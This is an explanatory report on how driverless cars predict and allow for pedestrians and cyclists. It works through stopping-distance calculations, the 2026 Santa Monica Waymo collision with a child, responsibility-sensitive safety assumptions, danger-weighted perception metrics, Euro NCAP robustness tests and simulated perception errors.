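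Vision-language models might transfer better because they learn from far more varied material. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for the task, outperformed existing methods on JAAD. But JAAD has been public since 2017, so a fair test would have to establish that Gemini was not trained on its videos. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) reports that adding the car's speed, its changes over time and wording about timing to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 19.8 per cent. Part of this gain may again come from the human driver's reactions.

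### Cyclists

Cyclists move fast and cannot step sideways, which makes them in some ways as predictable as cars, but they often ignore lane boundaries and can change direction as suddenly as pedestrians. *Great GATsBi* (Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical model of the bicycle with a social model of how riders respond to their neighbours. The researchers report lower errors than earlier methods. The physical model worked well over short periods, while the social model was better over longer ones and could predict when a rider would move out to overtake. Of the four purely physical models tested, the one that assumed constant velocity was the most accurate at every interval from one to four seconds.

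Their data came from an hour of riding on a circular track, with between 6 and 22 bicycles at a time and no cars or junctions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a rider who turns across a robotaxi's path, where assuming constant velocity fails badly. If a cyclist riding at 18 km/h makes a right-angle turn, a straight-line forecast is wrong by about 14 metres two seconds after the turn.

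An arm signal could give warning of that turn, but examples are scarce. For *BikeActions*, Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) recorded road users in Munich from a bicycle fitted with a camera and two lidars. Of the 852 labelled samples, 62 show a cyclist signalling left and 67 signalling right. With 15 per cent of the samples set aside for testing, the test set has about 19 signals, too few to measure a miss rate with any precision. The team recorded only in dry daylight, and dropped waiting cyclists from the labels because it had too few examples. Riders may also turn without signalling, and the dataset can't show how often a car would predict those turns.

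### People respond to the car

All these tests compare a forecast with what somebody did in a recording, which the software cannot influence. On the road, a pedestrian at a crossing also reacts to the car, and is more likely to step out if it slows and to wait if it speeds up. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite this dependence as one reason why a lower displacement error does not necessarily lead to better driving.

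Ignoring how people respond to a car can leave it unable to move. Suppose people are standing 3 metres apart in a busy street, and the software assumes that each could move in any direction at up to half a metre per second. After four seconds, each person could be anywhere in a circle 4 metres wide. The circles overlap, so the planner finds no safe way through, even though people would make room for a slowly approaching car. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). They argued that more accurate forecasts of each person's movement would not solve it, because people get through crowds by adjusting to one another.

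Joint prediction and planning forecasts how people would respond to each path the car might take. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) uses this approach for other vehicles, basing its forecasts on the car's own goal. For pedestrians, however, recorded traffic can be misleading. People usually wait when a driver keeps going, but often the driver kept going because the person had already stopped. Software that assumes the driver's choice made the person wait will overestimate how reliably people give way. A safer design lets the car edge forward when it expects people to make room, but only at a speed from which it can stop if they don't.

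That caution may change how people behave. Adam Millard-Ball, in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), compared crossing the road to a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver risks meeting someone distracted, drunk or aggressive. If people know that a driverless car will always yield, they risk little by stepping out whenever they like. Millard-Ball suggested that this could make city centres friendlier to pedestrians but driverless cars slower and less attractive to use. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but no car can stop instantly, and pedestrians cannot be sure that a car's sensors have detected them. Stepping out without looking also remains dangerous while human drivers share the road.

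Early field evidence showed little sign of such exploitation. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat and observed 67 people who met the apparently empty car. Most interactions went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as somebody was about to cross. But these people were meeting an unfamiliar car for the first time, while Millard-Ball's prediction concerns people who have learned from experience that the cars yield. Testing it would require observing the same crossings over several years as robotaxis became familiar.

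### Displays that announce what the car will do

A driver can nod or wave to tell a pedestrian to cross. Designers have proposed replacing these gestures with lights, symbols or text on the outside of driverless cars. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Clamann, Aubert and Cummings tested several designs on a vehicle that appeared to drive itself. People deciding whether to cross relied mainly on familiar cues such as the vehicle's distance, and much less on the display.

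Displays can also mislead people who do rely on them. A green light might mean that the car is about to go or that the pedestrian may cross. The word "walk" can be worse, because the car in the next lane may not be stopping. If two people are waiting, one may step into the road because of a message meant for the other.

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) used virtual reality to study how pedestrians respond to faulty displays on cars. The 18 participants began with very high trust. Trust fell sharply among those who saw incorrect messages but soon recovered, and their crossing behaviour followed the same pattern. The sample was small and nobody faced real traffic, but the quick recovery is worrying because people have little reason to keep checking whether the car is slowing down if its display is usually right. Early, obvious braking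 gives pedestrians better evidence because they can see it directly, without interpreting a symbol.

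## How should a car drive where a person may step out or needs room?

A predictor can forecast the movements only of people the sensors have detected. If a child is standing hidden behind a van, her main protection is the car's speed before she comes into view.

### From visible distance to speed

A car keeps its speed until the brakes come on, then slows down. If v is its speed in metres per second, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, it stops in

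d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 17 mph (27 km/h), v is 7.6. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 3.8 metres before it starts to brake and 4.1 metres while braking, or 7.9 metres in all. Solving the same equation for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within a visible gap of g metres:

v = √(a²t² + 2ag) − at

With the same reaction time and braking, the car can drive at 12 mph if the nearest place where somebody could come out is 5 metres away, 20 mph if it is 10 metres away and 30 mph if it is 20 metres away. This distance is usually much longer on an open road, but it may be only a few metres beside a row of stopped vehicles.

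### Planning for people the sensors cannot see

Occlusion-aware planning treats such places as if they might contain someone. The software works out which parts of the street its sensors cannot see. It places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area, assumes a top speed for that person, and calculates everywhere they could be after a tenth of a second, two tenths and so on. It then looks for a path and speed that avoid them. When the car moves forward and its sensors show that a gap is empty, the software removes the imaginary pedestrian and the car can speed up again.

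Suppose the car passes a queue of stopped vehicles with c metres between its side and theirs, and someone comes out at u metres per second. That person reaches the car's path after c/u seconds. If the car's front has gone by, it can no longer hit them, though they may still run into its side. Otherwise the car has to stop in time. One of these will always happen, whenever the person comes out, if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car travels in c/u seconds, which means

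v ≤ 2a × (c/u − t)

| Clearance | Adult walking out at 1.5 m/s | Child running out at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 mph | No speed is low enough |
| 1.5 m | 16 mph | No speed is low enough |
| 2 m | 26 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 47 mph | 16 mph |

Moving over by a metre helps a great deal if the lane is wide enough. But a car that always allowed for a running child could hardly use an ordinary street with parked cars. A practical planner therefore accounts for both how likely a hidden person is and how badly a collision would hurt them. It might allow a small risk of contact at walking pace but not at 20 mph. The likelihood of a hidden person depends on the place and time, so the car can use a map and a clock to identify clear cases of higher risk, such as near a school at half past eight in the morning.

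### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the fullest public account. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

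The first reports differed from the NTSB's account. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. In the NTSB's account, the Suburban did hide her from the robotaxi, but it was waiting its turn at a stop sign. That makes the hazard more ordinary, because any driver leaving a school at drop-off time may meet such a queue, and a child may get out of any car in it. Police said she crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. This may matter for legal fault, but such a crossing is still foreseeable.

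The impact happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but a car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating gently, at about 1 metre per second squared. Newton also says the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the preliminary account contains no such finding.

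Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not published an impact speed. Wessling noted in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (2026) that the comparison was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video.

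### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo does not name the model in its post, but it is probably NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe it. The model represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger, and it draws on recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Its response time follows a straight line:

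response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. The model driver takes longer to respond to a car drifting slowly out of its lane, which has a long ramp-up, than to a child darting out, which has a short one. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the model driver faster and harder to beat.

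No human could match this model driver in some respects. It never looks away from the road, whereas every real driver sometimes does, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge. The software also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turned out best, while a real driver has to choose in advance. When the model replaced the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes, it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk.

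But the model is a benchmark for reactions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that reaction time starts at the first surprising evidence, which in Santa Monica was presumably the girl coming into view. The approach speed was already set by then. Waymo does not give its model driver's approach speed, but "in this same situation" suggests 17 mph. A careful driver might have passed that queue more slowly.

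The published speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the robotaxi reacted in half a second and braked at 7 metres per second squared, it needed 7.9 metres to stop but was about 7.4 metres from the point of impact when the girl appeared. To hit her at 14 mph while braking equally hard, the model driver must have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi. The table shows what would have happened at other approach speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

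| Approach speed | Impact speed with the robotaxi's reaction | Impact speed with the model driver's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver with the slower reaction who approached at 13 mph would therefore have done better than the robotaxi did at 17 mph. The exact figures depend on the assumed reaction time and braking, and a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she stepped out. Still, approaching a few miles per hour slower could easily matter more than reacting 0.3 seconds faster.

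The top row supports Waymo. A driver at the posted limit would have hit the girl hard, and many people drive faster than that near schools. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, made a similar point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, saying that Waymo's cars keep to the limit, unlike many humans in a school zone. The robotaxi probably did better than a typical driver would have, but that doesn't show it did as well as a careful one. NHTSA is investigating a closely related question, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" with a school and young pedestrians nearby.

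That investigation began on 28 January. According to Waymo's reply to NHTSA, the agency has asked how the company's cars identify school zones, determine the speed limit there and detect groups of children. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have reached a conclusion by November 2026, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition, received on 23 September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones while the ADS is driving. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. The agency opened its review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026), which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. Nobody has established that the claim is true. If it is, the extra speed would matter, because a car needs 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph but only 6.6 metres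 from 15 mph.

### What may a car assume about other people?

Every occlusion-aware planner needs a figure for how fast a hidden person might move, and somebody has to choose it. Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems, proposed a way to make such choices explicit in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Developers write down what they assume about other road users, derive the safe distances from those assumptions, and program a "proper response" for whenever a distance becomes too short. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

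d = v₁ρ + ½αρ² + (v₁ + αρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to α during its response time ρ, after which it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the car in front will brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is half a second, and α, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The car behind must stay at least 23 metres back. If the developers assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 19 metres.

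RSS proves that a car will never run into the car in front, provided its assumptions hold and the car measures everything correctly. The proof covers speeds and distances nobody has tested, but it doesn't apply if the car in front hits a lorry and stops dead, or if the detector misses a pedestrian. RSS also requires caution where visibility is limited, and the calculation is similar to the one for the queue of stopped vehicles. If that calculation assumes children run at no more than 3 metres per second, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs at 4.

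IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make, such as how fast a pedestrian may move or how hard a vehicle may brake. Whoever applies the standard chooses the numbers. Researchers can measure how fast nine-year-olds run, but those measurements don't determine whether a car should allow for an average child, 95 in 100 children or the fastest in the school. With 3 metres of clearance, a car can travel at 47 mph if it allows for someone walking, but only 16 mph if it allows for a running child. The choice is a value judgement, because a lower speed delays the passengers and the drivers behind while a higher speed puts the child at more risk.

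Waymo has made a related choice in its own tests. Kusano and colleagues count a simulated collision with an adult pedestrian as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 10 per cent. For a child they set the threshold at 1.5 per cent, because their injury curves don't account for age and a car is more likely to hit a small child with the lower part of its front. A lower threshold for children is easy to defend, but the exact figure of 1.5 per cent is a judgement.

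It also matters who chooses these values, because under RSS a car that keeps to its assumptions is not to blame for a crash in which somebody else breaks them. A manufacturer that picks its own values therefore has a reason to set them so that a running child falls outside the assumptions.

### Room for cyclists

A cyclist is usually in full view, and the difficulty is leaving enough space. California requires drivers to stay at least three feet (91 centimetres) from a cyclist they pass, and to change lanes where they safely can. A large car centred in a 3-metre lane leaves only 90 centimetres to a cyclist in the middle of the cycle lane beside it, just under California's minimum, even if the car knows its position perfectly. At 50 km/h, the car takes about three quarters of a second to pass a cyclist doing 18 km/h. A rider who swerves round a pothole at 1 metre per second would cross most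 of the gap in that time. The car should therefore move over before it draws level, or wait behind if it has no room.

Turning right across a cycle lane endangers riders behind the car. A car 5 metres long that turns at 10 km/h blocks a 1.5-metre cycle lane for about 2.3 seconds. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 12 metres in that time, so the software has to track cyclists to at least that distance behind the car, and preferably much farther. In California, drivers turning right have to merge into the cycle lane beforehand. This puts cyclists behind or ahead of the car instead of alongside it, but the car still needs a gap to merge.

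Robotaxis stop more often than private cars to let people in and out, and they have no driver to tell a passenger to look before opening the door. A cyclist 20 metres back arrives in four seconds. The car can warn the passenger or delay unlocking the door, but it is better to stop right against the kerb, so that nobody tries to ride between the car and the kerb. Stopping in a cycle lane forces riders into traffic. In a 2025 lawsuit over injuries in San Francisco, a cyclist alleges that a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo car into her path, and that she then hit a second Waymo car that was in the cycle lane.

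Cyclists can be hidden too. In February 2024 a Waymo car hit a cyclist at a junction in San Francisco. According to Wessling, the rider was following closely behind a large lorry and turned left in front of the car as the car entered the junction. An occlusion-aware planner would assume that a passing lorry may hide someone, just as a parked one may. A rider 5 metres behind the lorry at 18 km/h comes into view about a second after the lorry passes, so a short pause would often be enough.

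The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA leave out close passes and blocked cycle lanes unless somebody gets hurt, so the reports do not show how often robotaxis crowd cyclists.

### What caution costs

Driving past 100 metres of queuing cars at 15 mph instead of 25 takes six seconds longer, which is a reasonable delay outside a school. But parked cars line much of a typical city, and the same reduction over a whole 5-kilometre trip would add about five minutes and hold up everyone behind. So the software needs to choose where to slow down, and an operator can also choose when to offer rides. After the school-bus violations, Atlanta's school district, like Austin's, asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

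Critics of cautious robotaxis also worry about rear-end crashes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), 82 of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026 happened while its car was stopped. The count does not separate necessary stops, such as waiting at a red light, from overly cautious ones, so it does not show that caution caused the crashes. Such crashes can be serious for people on two wheels. The article mentions a motorcyclist in Arizona who died after hitting a Waymo car in 2025, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault.

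How a car slows down affects its risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a driver follows a robotaxi at 25 mph and reacts after one second. If the robotaxi brakes hard to a stop and the driver then brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 11 metres, which is more than many drivers leave. If the robotaxi instead slows to 15 mph and the driver does the same a second later, the gap shrinks by only 4.5 metres. A car that slows down gently before it reaches a hidden area is less likely to need an emergency stop there.

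### Borrowing another pair of eyes

A camera on a lamp post outside the school might have had the girl in view while the Suburban still hid her from the robotaxi. At 17 mph, a warning one second earlier gives the car another 7.6 metres to brake in, nearly its whole stopping distance. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, in which vehicles share sensor data with each other and with roadside units. It reports that sharing processed lidar data significantly improves detection on research datasets. Those gains come from prepared recordings and simulations, so they don't show how many collisions the technology would prevent on a real street.

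The survey lists late or lost messages and mismatched positions among the practical obstacles. If a message takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, a child running at 3 metres per second will be 60 centimetres from where the roadside unit measured her. The unit reports her position on the map, so the car needs to know its own map position to work out how far away she is. An error of half a metre could make the car place her on the wrong side of its path. Such errors cancel out when the car measures a pedestrian's position itself.

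A warning that someone is behind the Suburban is a good reason to slow down, even if it is slightly out of date. The lack of a warning is much weaker evidence that nobody is there, because the message may have been lost, the camera may be dirty or the street may have no roadside unit. A car that sped up whenever it received no warning would be more dangerous than one with no connection.

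## How is perception tested before deployment?

Before a company lets its software drive among people, it needs evidence of how often the software fails to detect them, such as when a child steps out from a queue of vehicles, and what the car does when that happens. Developers and independent testers gather this evidence in four main ways.

| Test | What testers control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
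| Recorded dataset | The images, which are the same for every detector, and the labels that give the right answers | The car's response, because nothing it does can change a recording |
| Test track | Speeds, paths and positions, repeatable to within centimetres | Real people, most weather and most of a street's clutter |
| Simulation | Everything, including collisions too dangerous to stage | Whatever the simulator's developers modelled wrongly or not at all |
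| Supervised road driving | The route, the time of day and the software version | Control over events, which may be rare and never repeat exactly |

### What an average score hides

A dataset test compares the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which the corruption benchmarks also use. Testers usually judge each detected box by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the human-drawn box divided by the total area the two cover. The box counts as correct if this exceeds a minimum such as 50 per cent. Testers then take the boxes in order of confidence score, highest first, and calculate precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all object types.

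Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians, and the detector's boxes, in order of confidence, are right, right, a phantom and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first and second pedestrians and 3/4 when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth, so

average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

The result is 0.69 whether the missed fourth pedestrian is a child 15 metres in front of the car or an adult 80 metres away on the far pavement. If the test set contains as many cars as pedestrians, missing a car parked 80 metres away lowers the average for cars by the same amount.

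The overlap rule also penalises small position errors heavily when objects are narrow. If a pedestrian's box is 50 centimetres wide and the detector places it 20 centimetres to one side, the overlap is only 43 per cent and the detection counts as wrong, although a planner could use it. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) avoids this by measuring the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground. Half of the score is average precision, and the other half reflects errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes. The score still gives near and distant objects equal weight.

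### Scores weighted by danger

The simplest remedy is to divide each object's weight by its distance from the car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for an object's speed, orientation and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection in one score between 0 and 1, because a lane detection error can change which objects matter. *EPSM* cautions that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

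Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, concentrate on the direction of an error. Suppose a lorry 10 metres long is standing with its rear 20 metres ahead of the car. One detector places it a metre too far away and another a metre too near. Both boxes overlap the real one by 9/11, or 82 per cent, but the first gives the planner a metre of free road that doesn't exist. The metric multiplies two quantities:

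score = share of the object's outline that the predicted box covers × (true distance / predicted distance, capped at 1)

The distance term is about 20/21, or 0.95, for the lorry placed too far away and 1 for the one placed too near. A detector could score well by drawing enormous boxes, so Liao and colleagues average the result with NDS, which penalises such boxes, and call the combined metric NDS-USC.

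Other metrics describe an error by its effect on driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the speed a car loses to persistent phantom objects and the hardest braking that a missed object requires. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at 2.4 metres per second squared to stop in time if it detects a child 40 metres ahead, and at 6.4 if it detects the child only at 15 metres. A missed parked car outside the car's path requires no braking. Planner-centric metrics measure how far the path planned from the detected objects differs from the path planned from the true ones.

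### Do better scores mean safer driving?

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested which metrics track driving performance. The same simulated car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres with each of 16 lidar detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the driving results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

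| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner-centric: average difference between paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Planner-centric: difference at the end of the path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Weighting average precision by distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighted metric favours overcautious cars that complete less of the route. The planner-centric metrics did worst, which is surprising because they measure the effect on the planner directly. They may have done badly because averaging over a whole route dilutes the few moments that matter. With only 16 detectors, though, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the smaller gaps in the table prove little.

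Liao and colleagues tested their own metric, NDS-USC, and report that its correlation with simulated collisions was 0.925, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for ordinary average precision (mAP). The correlation for mAP was 0.903 in the other study, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the choice of detectors, planner and simulator.

Dataset scores are less reliable for networks that output steering or a path. A small steering error can take the car to a position the recording doesn't contain, where the network makes a larger error. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction errors can drive very differently. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker link between dataset results and simulated driving than earlier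 studies had.

Danger-weighted scores are probably a better way to choose between detectors than mAP alone, and they are quick to calculate. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the metrics for a detector, but three days to test it in the simulator. Developers can also apply the idea in training. When Liao and colleagues trained an end-to-end network with more emphasis on the near side of each object, its collision rate fell by nearly 30 per cent.

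### Test tracks and Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. Its crash-avoidance tests cover driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. A good result is not evidence that a car could drive without a human.

In a typical test, robots drive the car towards a moving dummy at a set speed. Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that manufacturers can tune a system to such fixed conditions, and that its performance may then fall when the conditions change slightly. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has therefore tested more combinations of speed and impact point. The old test with a car braking ahead of the test car had four cases, while the new one has eleven speed combinations and seven impact points.

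Euro NCAP has also added "robustness layers", which are controlled changes to a standard test. One group varies the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading, or replaces the steering robot with normal human driving. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the prediction on the track with one randomly chosen layer per scenario. The other group covers perception and includes unusual clothing or vehicle types, rain, fog, dirt, darkness, low sun, headlamp glare, roadside clutter and partly hidden targets.

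The checks on the perception layers are much weaker. Manufacturers mainly submit their own road data, although Euro NCAP can ask for a track test of some layers, such as darkness and clutter. For rain, fog and low sun, the function only has to remain available, and its performance may fall somewhat. About 80 per cent of the points for frontal and lane-departure collisions come from the standard range of tests, 10 per cent from more extreme speeds and impact points, and 10 per cent from all the robustness layers together. A car could therefore score well with little evidence of how well it detects people in fog.

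Early trials suggest that the variations matter. Palao and colleagues describe tests of four cars with an adult dummy crossing from the far side of the road. Testers dressed the dummy in dark or high-visibility clothing, kept its legs still, or added a speed bump, traffic cones or a parked car. Some systems that scored highly in the standard test braked much less effectively after small changes such as adding the cones. Changes to the target's speed, path or starting position caused large losses in performance more often than changes to its surroundings or appearance.

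Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested the sensors separately from the braking in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. They fitted a saloon with one camera and one long-range radar and drove it towards car-shaped targets, while satellite receivers measured the true distance to within 2 centimetres. They counted how often each sensor detected the target at distances of up to 150 metres. The camera's detection rate and distance estimates were clearly worse at night, while the radar was hardly affected. Turning the target to a different angle also reduced the camera's detection rate beyond 100 metres. In most tests with a target crossing from the side, neither sensor detected it early enough for a useful comparison.

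Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That conclusion is premature, because they did not test in rain, fog or low sun, vary the target's appearance, or use pedestrian or cyclist targets. They did not vary appearance because detectors learn from real people and vehicles and may not recognise an altered dummy, so a miss on the track could be due to the dummy rather than the detector.

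*From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, used crash data to determine which variations would be realistic. The study was part of VERDAS, a Swedish project that helped design the pedestrian layers. In the Swedish data and the weighted German data, crashes in which the car and the pedestrian were crossing on straight paths accounted for 52 to 53 per cent of car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63 to 71 per cent of the deaths. The team also examined 140 individual crashes of this kind. Posts, fences or other clutter stood near the pedestrian in 124 of them, and the pedestrian was at least partly hidden in 67.

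The team did not choose these cases at random or compare them with similar streets where no crash happened. The counts therefore show that an empty test track is unrealistic, but they do not show that posts cause detectors to miss people. The 2026 tests also add only one layer at a time, whereas a pedestrian on a real street at night may be wearing dark clothes and standing behind a row of posts. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* describes a follow-up project, completed in October 2026, that developed similar tests for cyclists.

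### Simulating the sensors or only their mistakes

A simulator can generate camera images and lidar and radar echoes for the car's real perception software to process. This tests the whole chain, but it takes a lot of computing, and the reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces light, fog and skin.

A perception error model leaves out the sensors and reproduces only the mistakes. The simulator already has the exact position of everything in its virtual street, so the model can alter that information before passing it to the planner. *CoPEM* (2022) writes this as

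perceived world = true world + perception error

For each set of conditions, such as an area around the car, the model gives the probability that the system detects an object and the distribution of errors in the object's measured position, speed and so on. For a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, developers might find from recorded drives that the system detects 95 per cent of people and that its distance errors have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. The simulator then generates random errors that match these figures. This is fast, and developers can make the errors larger or more frequent to see how much the planner can tolerate. But the model contains only errors that somebody has measured or thought of. As Nascimento and colleagues point out, some models only alter objects that exist in the simulated scene, so they may never simulate the detection of an object that isn't there.

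### Why runs of misses matter

Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulation drew a new random number for each camera frame. This is a common shortcut, but real misses cluster in consecutive frames, because whatever hides a person in one frame usually hides them in the next.

Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 20 per cent of them. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, including the distance it covers in a half-second reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 34 metres ahead, the car has just under a second to spare, so it can still stop in time unless the detector misses the pedestrian in all of the first ten frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million.

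To produce runs, the model can give the detector a fixed chance of recovering after each missed frame. If that chance is 10 per cent, a run lasts ten frames on average. The probability of missing the first frame is still 0.2, but each of the next nine misses now has a probability of 0.9:

0.2 × 0.9⁹ = 0.077, or about 1 in 13

| Average length of a run | Share of frames missed | Probability of missing the first ten frames |
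|---|---|---|
| 0.125 seconds (independent misses) | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.3 seconds | 20% | 1 in 190 |
| 1 second | 20% | 1 in 13 |
| 2 seconds | 20% | 1 in 8 |

The detector's recall is 80 per cent in every row, so a dataset test that counts frames would give every row the same score. If the detector first reports the pedestrian after 1.5 seconds, the car hits them at about 37 km/h.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found the same pattern in simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose as the detection rate increased to about 75 per cent of frames, then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. *PEM* (2023) adds that no perception metric transfers easily to every planner, because perception requirements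 vary with driving style. A planner that keeps a pedestrian in memory for two seconds after the last detection can tolerate much longer gaps than one that drops the pedestrian immediately.

### Which injected errors cause collisions?

Nascimento and colleagues simulated 18,356 junction crossings, which show how much each type of inserted error affects the odds of a collision. The simulated car had to find a gap between five vehicles that had right of way and were travelling at up to 54 km/h. It collided in roughly 1 per cent of the runs without inserted errors. The table compares the odds of a collision for each type of error with the odds in those runs.

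| Inserted error | Collision odds relative to runs without it |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| The car cannot see part of its surroundings | 4.9 times |
| Every vehicle appears in the wrong direction | 2.5 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Every vehicle appears too near or too far | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

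A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the vehicles' apparent positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. When the missing or phantom vehicle was third in the queue, collisions were less common than with no error. These differences probably reflect the layout of this junction and the timing of its traffic, so the errors may rank differently elsewhere.

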